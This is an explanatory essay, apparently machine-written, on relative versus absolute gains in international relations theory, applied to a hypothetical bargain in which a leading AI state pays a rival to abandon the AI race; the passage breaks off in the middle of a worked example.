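# Relative gains in international relations and the sharing of AI wealth between rival states

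## Relative gains and the offer to share AI wealth

A state's absolute gain from a bargain is what it gains compared with having no bargain. Its relative gain is what it gains compared with what another state gains. Since the 1980s, scholars have debated which matters more to governments, mostly in relation to trade, alliances and arms. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). A state that leads in AI might offer a trailing rival a large, lasting payment from the wealth it expects advanced AI to create, on condition that the rival stops racing to catch up. If both sides kept to the terms, the trailing state would become much richer than it is now but would be unable to defend itself against the leader.

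Both sides would have reasons to consider such an offer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race leaves less time and money for making AI systems safe, and could end in war or in humans losing control of the systems. A leader that bought out its rival could slow down. The trailing state would escape the same dangers and collect an income instead of paying for a race it might lose. But it would also lose the means to stop the leader from doing as it liked afterwards, and that loss is harder to value.

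### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose that a leading state has a yearly income of 100 and a trailing state has 60. A bargain would raise the leader's income to 150 and the trailing state's to 80. The trailing state's absolute gain is 80 − 60 = 20. Its relative gain is 20 − 50 = −30, because the leader gains 30 more than it does. The trailing state would sign if it cared only about absolute gains and refuse if it cared only about relative gains. In the second case, it might even prefer a quarrel that lowered its own income by 5 and the leader's by 20, which would give it a relative gain of 15. Most governments presumably fall between these extremes. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the mixture in a formula with a sensitivity coefficient, *k*, for how heavily a state counts a partner's larger gain as its own loss.

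Whether a state gains or loses relative to another can depend on how one measures the gap. If the bargain raised the leader to 120 and the trailing state to 75, the difference between them would widen from 40 to 45, but the trailing state's income would rise from 60 to 62.5 per cent of the leader's. The trailing state would therefore have a relative loss by the first measure and a relative gain by the second.

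The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. The Open University's free online course *China and the USA* describes an absolute gain as being better off than before. This usually works for a tariff agreement, since the world without the agreement looks much like the world before it. But if the trailing state in an AI race turns the offer down, the race goes on, and the state's position in ten years may be nothing like its position today. The offer should therefore be compared with what an Open University glossary calls the fall-back position, meaning what a party could gain without the deal. A state that expects to lose the race anyway would give up little by leaving it, so a payment that is generous to that state could be insulting to one that expects to catch up and would give up a great deal.

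Income is also only one of the things that the AI bargain would change. In most economic bargains wealth and military strength move together, and the Open University course gives this as the reason why realists, who put security and power at the centre of politics between states, watch economic capabilities at all: a richer state can build a bigger or more effective army. A state that gained less than its partner from a trade deal would still have gained something that it could spend on arms. The AI offer loosens this connection, because what the leader would hand over is a wealth transfer, that is, money or goods without the technology or control that produced them. (Benefit-sharing is the wider term, for any arrangement that spreads the gains from AI to other states, whether by money, access, resources or technology.)

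In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many advanced AI chips it has and on the quality of the AI systems that run on them, since these could do the work of a skilled labour force. If they are right, a state that lived on transfers would have a rich country's income but few of the means of earning it. Even if the leader paid so much that the trailing state gained more income than the leader did, the trailing state would still lose heavily in relative military strength.

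Military dominance here means a lead so large that the other side could not resist or deter the leader. Hendrycks and his co-authors separate two levels of advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries by means such as a cyberweapon that wrecks critical infrastructure, even though their nuclear weapons still worked as a deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also cancel the nuclear deterrent and decide its rivals' fate. Against a trailing state that has nuclear weapons, only a strategic monopoly amounts to full military dominance. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector would be defenceless well before that point.

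### Anarchy, neorealism and neoliberal institutionalism

Theorists of international relations start from the fact that states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can protect them or enforce their promises. The term does not imply chaos or violence, as Mearsheimer (1994) stresses in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. If one company breaks a contract with another, the other can go to court. But if a dominant state had promised to share its AI wealth and stopped its payments in the twentieth year, the trailing state would have no court to turn to and, by then, no army strong enough to enforce the claim. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later be able and willing to break it.

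Neorealism, also called structural realism, is the theory that anarchy makes states guard their security and relative power first. Its founder, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, assumed that states are the key actors in a system with no authority above them and that their primary motive is to survive, as Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*. From these assumptions Waltz deduced that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. In a passage that the Open University course reprints, he argued that two states will not cooperate, even for large absolute gains, so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. This fear does not require envy or malice, because the trailing state cannot know what the leader will want later. Mearsheimer adds that a state's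 intentions can be benign one day and malign the next.

Neoliberal institutionalists (neoliberals for short, unrelated to the economic policy of that name) accept most of these premises but hold that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy with the help of rules, monitoring and repeated dealing. Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin, two leading neoliberals, argue in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that international institutions supply information about what others are doing, make deals easier to reach and promises more credible, and help states settle on one of several possible agreements. Each state then keeps its side of an agreement because it expects the others to respond in kind. Neoliberals do not expect cooperation where states have no significant interests in common.

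Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* gives the usual summary of the debate, in which neoliberals assume that states focus primarily on absolute gains and structural realists assume that states are largely concerned with relative gains. Keohane and Martin put the neoliberal position more cautiously. They think relative gains matter a good deal in some circumstances and little in others, depending for example on how many major powers there are and whether military technology favours attack or defence. Both conditions are open to dispute in the case of AI, so neither school's assumption can settle how a state would answer the leader's offer.

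### Three reasons to care about position

A government might dislike falling behind because it worries about its security, its bargaining power or its status. Leaders often mention these concerns together in speeches, but each calls for a different assurance.

Neorealists' main reason for thinking states care about relative gains is security. A state that falls far enough behind may be attacked or conquered, or may have to disarm on another's terms. Governments have considered drastic steps to avoid such a position. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could mature. For its security, a trailing state would want a limit on what the leader could do with its lead, and a way to check that the leader kept to it.

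Bargaining power would be at stake even if the leader never used force. States regularly bargain over borders, fishing grounds, technical standards and debts, and the side that would lose less by walking away tends to get its way. The Open University course lists bargaining power as a motive separate from survival. When one state depends on another much more than the other depends on it, the stronger side can threaten to exploit the dependence, and China and the United States have both long worried about access to oil for this reason. A yearly payment from the leader would create the same kind of dependence. The trailing state would also lose leverage that it has today. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a state can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks on the systems in training or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres.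 That threat would carry very little weight once the leader had secured its dominance.

Status is a state's rank in the eyes of other governments and of its own public. Only one state can be first, so a gain in rank for one is a loss for another, whatever happens to their incomes. Much less is known about how far status drives governments over AI than about the other two motives, and it is hard to distinguish from them in what leaders say. When President Donald Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he could have had any of the three in mind. A government that cared chiefly about status might accept terms that would seem odd from a military standpoint, such as a joint programme that carried its name and shared the credit. It might also refuse a very large sum because taking it would look like depending on the other side.

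### Rivals and allies behind the leader

Rendall and colleagues place the United States and China at the forefront of AI development, and Trump insists that his country is ahead of China "and all others". Some analysts expect such a lead to become military dominance. They think AI systems that help to build better AI systems could quickly turn a small advantage into a very large one, and the leading state might then find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that the rival could thwart these approaches with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics think espionage would soon wipe out any lead.

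It is also unclear whether China is in the kind of race that the offer is meant to end. Rendall and colleagues observe that, in public at least, China neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. A leading state that offered to pay for an end to the race might then be paying for restraint that already existed, or might persuade China that the race was worth winning.

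China and the United States are the hard case for any bargain of this kind. Each is the other's main military competitor, both have nuclear weapons, and they are at odds over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Any advantage one gains directly affects what the other can do in a crisis. Under the bargain, China would have to accept dominance by the state its armed forces prepare to resist.

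An ally of the leader, such as Britain or Japan, is in a different position from a rival. Its security already depends in part on American protection, so it may even welcome a stronger protector. Keohane and Martin remark that nobody thinks Britain is trying to become the most formidable military power in the world. The same is true of most middle powers, which have influence in their region but no prospect of matching the strongest states. There is theoretical support for treating these states differently from a direct rival. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), by Grieco, Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal, Snidal defends the result that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, though Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996), on trade after the Cold War, reaches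 a similar view for a different reason. It argues that where there are several powers and alliances can shift, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting back economic cooperation.

Allies still have reasons to hesitate. A protector that no longer needed their bases, chips or markets could demand more from them. Mearsheimer's point that intentions can change also applies to a friendly leading state, since one election could change its policy faster than an ally could rebuild an AI industry it had given up. A middle power outside any alliance would be as weak as an ally but without the protection. We can therefore infer little about whether China would accept a payment from evidence that allies would, and a Chinese refusal would not show that Britain or Brazil must refuse too.

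### Kinds of evidence

Because the bargain is still hypothetical, the evidence on it is indirect. A formal model can show when a state that cares about relative gains would refuse a deal that enriches it, for instance how large *k* must be or how little the state must expect to lose from war. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and estimating *k* for Beijing or Washington requires evidence of how governments have behaved. Trade and technology negotiations can show whether officials have given up gains because a partner stood to gain more. However, officials may refuse a deal for other reasons, such as pressure from a domestic industry, and tariffs seldom put a country's survival at stake.

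A closer comparison is with cases in which states were offered money or technology to remain weaker than they might have been, notably by giving up nuclear weapons programmes. These cases can show which promises recipients believed and what happened after they accepted. But there are few of them, and the states that made the offers did not gain from them dominance on the scale that some people expect from AI.

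Survey and laboratory experiments can separate motives that are mixed together in the historical record. A researcher can offer two groups the same gain, tell only one group that a rival will gain more, and compare their answers. The difference measures how much the rival's gain matters to the participants. Most participants are members of the public or students playing for small sums, not ministers responsible for a country's defence.

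Two further kinds of evidence concern AI itself. The first is detailed proposals for sharing its gains, together with mathematical models of paying a rival to leave the race. These can show how large the payment must be for the offer to work, who must be able to check compliance, and what would keep the leader paying, but not whether any government would find the terms credible. The second is how governments handle AI chips and models. This is the most direct evidence of how they weigh wealth against position in this field, because they already have to choose between selling these to a rival and holding them back. It is also the hardest to interpret, because they make these choices under commercial pressure and change them often.

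## The neorealist argument and the neoliberal replies

### From anarchy to relative gains

Kenneth Waltz set out the neorealist argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Under anarchy, nobody is obliged to rescue a state from attack, so a state that wants to survive must rely on its own strength and on whatever allies it can find. Strength is relative, since an army that could hold off a neighbour this year may be too small if the neighbour doubles its forces. A state must therefore consider how a bargain would change its strength compared with that of others, including its friends, because a partner may later become an enemy. In Waltz's example, two states would split a gain two to one. The state with the larger share could use it to damage or destroy the other, so the other may refuse a deal that would have made it richer.

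In the passage that the Open University reprints, Waltz argues that the structure of international politics limits cooperation in two ways. States worry about how gains will be divided, and they worry about depending on others for goods and services. An offer of AI wealth would raise both worries.

The argument requires only that war be possible, not likely. But Waltz gives no rule for how much more a partner must gain before a state refuses to cooperate.

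Joseph Grieco took the argument further in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), an article aimed at the neoliberals, and in a book, *Cooperation among Nations* (1990). He shares Waltz's premises about anarchy and security. He also holds that states act as single, rational agents, because the consequences of doing otherwise are so severe, and that international institutions affect cooperation only marginally. As Grieco reads them, the neoliberals of the 1980s disagree with him about what anarchy makes states want and how much institutions can reduce its effects.

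Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists". In a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), he describes their fundamental goal as "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Such a state wants to avoid losing ground but does not insist on coming first. If it believes that its partners are gaining more, it will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it, even if that means giving up large absolute gains. A trailing state in an AI race that fitted this description might well accept second place, provided the distance to the leader did not grow.

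### Grieco's formula and what moves *k*

Grieco put the idea into a formula for the value, or utility, that a state attaches to a bargain:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is the sensitivity coefficient. If the two gain equally, the second term is zero and the state judges the bargain by its own gain alone. If the partner gains more, the state subtracts the gap multiplied by *k*. A gap in the state's own favour adds to the bargain's value, though Grieco thinks gaps in the partner's favour matter more. By contrast, the neoliberal state in his account has the formula *U* = *V*, so its partner's gain has no effect.

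Grieco argues that *k* varies from case to case but is always greater than zero, even between allies. It is lower among long-standing allies who face a common enemy, because a partner's extra strength also helps protect the state. It is higher between adversaries, when a state's power is already declining, when the bargain concerns security more than prosperity, and when a partner could easily turn its gains into military capabilities. Most of these conditions would raise *k* for China if the United States made the offer. China's overall power has been growing, which would tend to lower *k*, but a government that expected to lose an AI race might still see itself as in decline.

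If a state accepts any bargain with *U* above zero, it accepts one in which its partner gains more only when *k* is below *V* ÷ (*W* − *V*), its own gain divided by the gap. Suppose a bargain brings the trailing state 50 and the leader 100, the two-to-one split that worried Waltz. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Grieco.) For the trailing state, *U* is 50 − 50*k*, so it accepts only if *k* is below 1. If the leader hands over 20 of its gain, the gains become 70 and 80, *U* becomes 70 − 10*k*, and the trailing state accepts at any *k* below 7. The transfer has such a large effect because each unit adds one to the trailing state's gain and takes one from the leader's, which shrinks the gap by two. At a transfer of 25, the gains are equal and *k* no longer matters.

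Lieshout objects that the formula does not match Grieco's own words. Suppose that a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60. By the rule in Grieco's text, the state should refuse because its partner gains more. But with a *k* of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5, so the state barely accepts. Lieshout also points out that under the formula, a gap of a single unit would hardly ever prevent agreement. He concludes that the formula does not adequately represent how realists think states value bargains. One could equally conclude that the formula is the better of Grieco's two statements. It would be odd for a state to turn down 25 merely because its partner gained 26. Under the formula, the state instead weighs the size of the gap against the size of its gain. But "anarchy prevents cooperation" then becomes a claim about the value of *k*, which Grieco does not measure.

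### Side payments

Grieco thinks that states concerned about relative gains can still cooperate, because they regard a division of gains as balanced when it roughly preserves the distribution of capabilities that existed before they cooperated. To reach an acceptable division, the partners can adjust the terms, or the one that gains more can compensate the other with a side payment, which is something one party to a bargain gives another to win its agreement. A wealth transfer from an AI leader would be an exceptionally large side payment.

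How much compensation this takes depends on what "preserving the balance" means. In the earlier example, a bargain raised the leader's income from 100 to 150 and the trailing state's from 60 to 80. The leader would have to hand over 6.25 to restore the old ratio, or 15 to make their gains equal. If it paid 6.25, it would still gain 17.5 more than its partner, which would lower the deal's value under the formula. Both sides could therefore claim to have offered a balanced bargain while disagreeing about the payment.

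Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's book, lists side payments among the subjects Grieco recommended for further research. Its example is the European Monetary System, through which members of the European Community limited swings in their exchange rates from 1979. Ireland and Italy received subsidies for joining the system, which the German mark dominated. The case shows that governments do use money to make an uneven arrangement acceptable. But Ireland and Italy were West Germany's partners in the Community, and the gap at issue was economic. Money could make up for it, at least in part, because the subsidies supplied the same kind of thing the two countries feared losing.

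Grieco also recommends escape clauses and safeguards. A state can commit more readily if it knows it can leave or renegotiate when the gap becomes dangerous. Under the AI bargain, such a clause would help the trailing state only while it could still resume the race. If its engineers had left and its chip factories had closed, the right to withdraw would give it little protection.

### When money cannot close the gap

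Now suppose the gap of 50 in the illustration is a military advantage. The leader keeps it whatever it pays, and the terms forbid the trailing state from spending the money on catching up. A payment raises the trailing state's own gain but does not change the gap. If *T* is the payment and *G* the military gap, the formula becomes *U* = *V* + *T* − *kG*. With a payment of 20, *U* is 70 − 50*k*, and the state accepts only if *k* is below 1.4, whereas before it would have accepted with *k* up to 7.

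| Payment to the trailing state | Accepts if money closes the gap | Accepts if the gap is military |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *k* below 1 | *k* below 1 |
| 20 | *k* below 7 | *k* below 1.4 |
| 25 | any *k* | *k* below 1.5 |
| 100 | any *k* | *k* below 3 |
| 300 | any *k* | *k* below 7 |

A leader whose total gain was 100 could not pay more than 100 without ending up worse off than with no bargain, so it could never win over a state with a *k* above 3. If AI brought the leader 1,000 and the military gap stayed at 50, the leader could afford to pay 300 or much more. The formula is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to buy off a rival, because for any fixed *k* there is a price at which the rival will agree.

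The payment is also easier for the leader to make when its lead is military. If its lead is in wealth, each unit it hands over also narrows that lead by two units. For a leader with a *k* of 3, a payment of 20 then costs 20 + (3 × 40) = 140 in Grieco's terms. If the lead is military and the payment doesn't reduce it, the same payment costs only 20. The leader would therefore be most willing to pay when the payment does least to reassure the other side.

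Realists would have good reason to distrust the formula's reassurance. It treats money and safety as interchangeable at a fixed rate, however much of either a state has. Lieshout, who otherwise accepts realist premises, assumes that each further unit of a good is worth less to a state than the one before. Suppose that money stops adding to the trailing state's satisfaction once its total gain reaches 200. If its *k* were above 4, it would then refuse a payment of any size. A state that regarded its survival as a condition of enjoying anything else would not trade safety for money at any rate. The payment is also only promised, whereas the military gap exists from the day the leader opens it. If the trailing state thought there was an even chance that the leader would default at once, it would value a promised 300 at 150.

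However, the bargain may not be the cause of the gap. Lieshout criticizes Grieco for ignoring the status quo, meaning what a state expects to happen if it does not cooperate. In his example, a state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance against a common enemy, but it will still join if the enemy would otherwise destroy it. Avoiding disaster can also justify accepting the worse half of a deal in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

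The same reasoning changes the AI example. A trailing state that was certain to fall 50 behind anyway would lose nothing further by signing, so any payment would be a gain. If it thought the chance of falling that far behind was one in two, and otherwise expected no gap, the bargain would add 25 to the gap it expected. A payment of 20 would then be enough at any *k* below 2.8. The race itself is also a burden. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) uses a formal model of states that are unsure of one another's territorial aims to show how arming to deter a rival makes the status quo less valuable to the state that arms, which in turn makes others less secure. A state that values its present position less should be more willing to give it up for a payment.

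### Cheating and what institutions do about it

Grieco's article was a reply to the neoliberal case against realist pessimism. Earlier liberals had made more ambitious claims. In the 1950s and 1960s, theorists of European integration thought that West European governments had largely stopped quarrelling over how to divide wealth and now argued about how to create more of it. These claims looked naive in the 1970s, when governments kept a firm hold on foreign policy and tension between East and West returned. Yet Western states went on cooperating over trade, debt and oil. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane tried to explain why without assuming that states had become less selfish.

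Keohane, quoted in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, set out to show that "Realism's pessimism about welfare-increasing cooperation is exaggerated", starting from premises similar to realism's about what states want. He assumed that states are rational egoists, each trying to do as well as it can for itself, and that a state neither gains nor loses simply because another does. On these assumptions, the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating. Two states might both do better by lowering tariffs, but each fears that it will lower its own and the other will not.

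Neoliberals usually use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, to explain why states fail to cooperate even when both would benefit. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each loses 5 instead of 1.

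Repeated play can change the result. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 under mutual defection and 3 under steady cooperation. If the game has no fixed end and each player will defect forever once the other has cheated, a cheater loses 1 less in the first round but 4 more in every later one. Neither player gains by cheating as long as both value the next round at least one fifth as much as the present one.

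In Keohane's theory, institutions make this mechanism work between states because regular meetings and shared information show who is complying and give each government a reputation to protect. Such a pact is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because it would be worse off breaking it.

Grieco replies that neoliberals have misread anarchy. They take it to mean that nobody can enforce agreements, but for realists it also means that nothing guarantees a state protection from another that sets out to destroy it. Fear of cheating and fear of a partner's larger gain are therefore separate problems, and neoliberal theory deals only with cheating. If the trailing state in the two-to-one illustration has a *k* of 2, it values the bargain at 50 − (2 × 50) = −50 even if both sides keep every promise, so proof that the leader was complying would not persuade it to accept. Grieco calls this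 an "amended Deadlock", because the state would rather both sides refused than both cooperated.

Concern for relative gains also makes cheating harder to prevent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the players lose the same amount if both cooperate, but a player that cheats finishes the round 10 ahead of the other. If both have a *k* of 1, the cheat values that lead as much as a gain of 10. Cooperation can then last only if each player values the next round at nearly three quarters of the present one, which requires much more patience than if they cared only about their own gains.

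Grieco adds that several features neoliberals recommend may put states off. A lasting agreement lets each side punish cheating later, but it also gives a gap in gains longer to grow, so a lead of 50 a year comes to 500 over a decade. Neoliberals prefer few partners because monitoring is easier, but Grieco thinks a state may prefer many, because it can offset a loss to one partner with a gain against another. Neoliberals also like agreements that bring benefits in several fields at once, while a realist state is wary of an industrial agreement that also helps its partner's army. An agreement on AI could raise this concern, since the same models and chips can serve business and the armed forces. Grieco tested these predictions on the trade codes of the Tokyo Round, a set of agreements from the 1970s, and judged that realism had done better than neoliberalism. But the predictions are about what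 states prefer, and a state may accept a long agreement with one partner if the gains are large enough.

The two theories also differ over the remedy. For Grieco, an institution that handled relative gains would have to limit how far one partner could pull ahead and give the partner losing ground a way to object. For an AI bargain, this might mean ceilings on the computing power the leader devoted to military systems, with inspectors to check them. Keohane's institutions could help with the inspections. But if the leader made full military dominance a condition of the bargain, it would not accept any ceilings for them to inspect.

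A political scientist who teaches the Prisoner's Dilemma points out that the neoliberal argument from repetition assumes both players will still be there for the next round. If one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The AI bargain has this kind of commitment problem, because the leader could defect without fear of retaliation once the trailing state had left the race. Charles Lipson, one of the neoliberals whom Grieco criticises, recognised a similar problem in 1984, arguing that cooperation is harder over security than over the economy because a single betrayal can do so much damage.

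James Fearon finds a different problem with the emphasis on cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he separates agreeing on terms from enforcing them. A long future makes enforcement easier, because states that cheat have more to lose, but it also makes agreement harder, because each state will live with the terms for longer and has more reason to hold out for better ones. On this view, two governments that cared only about absolute gains could still fail to agree on how to share AI wealth, and a permanent settlement might take longer to negotiate than a ten-year one.

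### Does concern for relative gains depend on conditions?

The neoliberal case went beyond cheating. Keohane and Martin claimed in 1995 that by specifying when institutions can help and when cooperation can occur, their theory also shows "under what conditions realist propositions are valid". On this view, realism is a special case that holds when states have strong reasons to fear one another. Mathematical work by Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell supported them by deriving such conditions.

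Lieshout reaches a similar conclusion from realist assumptions. He argues that differences in capabilities make states less sensitive to gaps in their gains, so a large country need not worry if a very small neighbour does well out of a trade deal. He adds that geographical or political distance limits how much states can affect each other, since a country can deploy less force the further it is from home. Distance may protect a state less against AI than against an army. A cyberattack can cross an ocean as easily as a river, so a trailing state far from an AI leader might have as much reason to fear it as a nearby state would.

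Realists can answer that they never denied any of this, since Grieco's *k* also varies. But he argues that it never falls to zero, because no alliance is certain to last. Waltz had less patience with attempts to qualify the argument. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he mocked liberals for wishing to take the politics out of politics and "the relative out of relative gains".

Once both sides accept that *k* varies, they disagree largely about its size and what drives it. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* reports Powell's criticism that the two schools have mistaken effects for causes. A state's concern for relative gains follows from its security environment, such as how easily one side could attack another. If so, realists cannot explain a refusal to cooperate by pointing to this concern, because the concern itself needs explaining, and neoliberals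 cannot assume it away.

On this view, a state's response depends less on the character of its government than on the terms it faces. China need not have a fixed *k* that decides its answer to an American offer. The same government might accept a payment that left its nuclear deterrent intact and reject ten times as much from a leader that could disable its missiles. Its *k* might also change while the agreement was in force. As the leader's military lead grew, the trailing state would become more sensitive to each further gain and less able to prevent it.

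### Dividing a fixed good

A more basic objection is that the contrast between absolute and relative gains is misleading. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes this objection, drawing partly on the work of the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (2007). It argues that states can divide anything important enough to fight over, and that when they do, every gain for one is a loss for the other, as when two people share a dollar. If a good is fixed in size, there can be no absolute gain from the way it is divided.

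The example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China had largely imposed that line in 1962, so it kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. The goodwill that followed benefited both countries, but on this view it resulted from the agreement and did not change how they had divided the land.

This is persuasive as a point about territory, but it can leave the impression that neither side gains from a settlement. Suppose that two states dispute land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each of them 20, so each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Any division that gives both more than 30 is an absolute gain for both compared with war. Within that range, though, every extra unit for one state comes from the other, so a state can prefer an agreement to a war and still care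 intensely about which agreement it gets. India may have received the smaller part of what was in dispute and still have done better than it would have in another war.

The objection is useful for the AI bargain because it separates two kinds of gains, wealth and military advantage. AI wealth is not a fixed sum. If the race stopped and the technology worked as hoped, total income would be higher, and both states could be richer than they would have been otherwise. Military advantage is closer to the dollar on the table, because a state cannot become stronger than its rival without the rival becoming weaker than it. The leader could share the wealth almost without limit and still keep all of its military advantage. A trailing state that wanted some of that advantage would have to bargain for it separately, perhaps by asking for a cap on the leader's forces or for control over part of the computing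 power. Either concession would reduce the leader's dominance.

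## What formal models of relative gains show

Waltz and Grieco did not work out how large a gap in gains a state would tolerate, or why it might tolerate a gap with one partner but not another. In the 1990s the political scientists Duncan Snidal, Robert Powell and James Morrow studied these questions with formal models. A formal model starts from mathematical assumptions about what each state wants and can do, and derives how the states would behave. It can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, though not whether governments really want what the model assumes. Several conclusions that realists had drawn from anarchy turned out to need further premises.

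### Two states that care only about position

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, studied competitions in which winning matters more than doing well. A simple payoff function expresses this motive:

*U* = (1 − *r*) × *V* + *r* × (*V* − *W*)

As before, *V* is the state's own gain and *W* its partner's. The weight *r* runs from 0, for a state that cares only about absolute gains, to 1, for a state that cares only about the gap. The formula and the numbers that follow are simplified illustrations, not taken from Snidal's article. The formula reduces to *U* = *V* − *rW*, so a state accepts a bargain when its own gain is more than *r* times its partner's. With an *r* of 0.5, it accepts any bargain that gives it more than half of what its partner gets. Grieco's formula leads to the same choices if *r* equals *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). For example, a *k* of 1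 corresponds to an *r* of 0.5.

When *r* is 1 for both states, they face a zero-sum game. A bargain that brings one state 60 and the other 40 is worth 20 to the first and −20 to the second, which refuses. An equal split is worth nothing to either. No bargain gives both states a reason to sign, however much wealth it creates.

A weaker concern for position can still change the choice the two states face. Suppose a joint scheme gives each state 4 if both join and 2 if both stay out. If only one joins, it gains nothing and the other gains 3. Two states that care only about absolute gains can cooperate easily here, because each does best by joining if it expects the other to join. With an *r* of 0.5, however, joining together is worth 2 to each, staying out while the other joins 3, staying out together 1, and joining alone −1.5. Each state now does better by staying out, whatever the other does,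 and they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Snidal agrees with realists that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states and gives a good reason to treat anarchy as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But neoliberals had already assumed a Prisoner's Dilemma and proposed repeated dealing as the remedy. In the example, cooperation can last if each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Snidal adds that relative gains matter much less if the original situation was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the example, a weight on relative gains below a quarter would not change the structure of the easier game.

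### Why the effect weakens with more states

In a model with three states that care only about relative gains, each state compares its gain with the average gain of the others. If A and B equally split a bargain worth 100 while C stays outside, A and B each improve their position by 50 − (50 + 0) ÷ 2 = 25, and C falls behind by 50. The three results still add up to zero, but A and B now have a reason to cooperate that they lacked when they were alone, because both move ahead of C.

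They can also tolerate an unequal split. If A takes 60 and B takes 40, B's result is 40 − (60 + 0) ÷ 2 = 10, so B accepts a deal it would refuse if A and B were the only states. B breaks even at one third of the gain, the two-to-one division that worried Waltz. With *n* states, the smallest acceptable share is 100 ÷ *n*.

| Number of states | Smallest acceptable share of a gain of 100 |
|---|---|
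| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 |

C would want a bargain of its own. If every pair of states made the same equal bargain, all three would be level again, and each would have signed partly to avoid being left behind. Concern for relative position can therefore push states into agreements as well as keep them out.

Snidal concluded that relative gains "cannot prop up the realist critique", but he made an exception for a system in which a small number of states are the most central. The averaging example shows why. Suppose that B fears A, and so gives A's gains a weight of nine tenths and C's only one tenth. B then needs about 47 of every 100, almost as much as in a world of two states. The share B needs depends mainly on how many states could endanger it, not on how many belong to the United Nations. For China, the United States dominates this calculation. A payment that lifted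 China further above Japan, India and Russia in income would be worth something to a government that watched all of them, but much less if the United States were the only state that could disarm China.

Other scholars doubt that adding states helps as much as Snidal supposes. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the result depends on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, objects that only two states cooperate in Snidal's model. It claims that his conclusions fail for public goods, meaning goods that also benefit states that don't help provide them, when many states are involved. The claim comes from a master's dissertation, but an example with three states reproduces the logic. Suppose A and B each lose 10 by slowing down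 their AI programmes, and all three states gain 20 from the lower risk of a catastrophe. A and B each come out 10 ahead, and C comes out 20 ahead. If A cared only about position, its payoff would be 10 − (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = −5. A would refuse at any *r* above two thirds, even though B gained exactly as much as it did. Two rivals that agreed to slow down might worry about the states that gained from their restraint without sharing in it.

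More states can also make it harder to avoid war. Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, finds that three states may have no agreement they all prefer to fighting, whereas two always have one if they are well informed and can keep their promises. Alliances are one way this can happen. Suppose three states must divide 100, and any two of them can defeat the third at a joint cost of 10. However they divide it, the two with the smallest shares hold at most 67 between them, and they could have 90 by fighting together. An AI settlement between Washington and Beijing would therefore need to take account of states outside the talks that could later join forces with one of them.

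### When a gap in wealth becomes a military threat

Snidal's states want to be ahead of others, whereas the states in Powell's 1991 model want only absolute gains. In Powell's model, however, a state that has pulled ahead may later use its lead to take what the other has by force. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains the approach by comparison with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to its market. Powell likewise keeps the states' aims fixed and changes their circumstances, and many of the differences between neorealism and neoliberalism then appear as special cases of one model.

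A two-stage example, much simpler than Powell's mathematics, shows the mechanism. Two states start with 50 each. A bargain would raise the leader to 120 and the trailing state to 80. Either state may then attack, and the winner takes both states' resources. States with equal resources have an even chance of winning, but a state with 60 per cent of the resources wins four times out of five. War costs each side an amount *c*.

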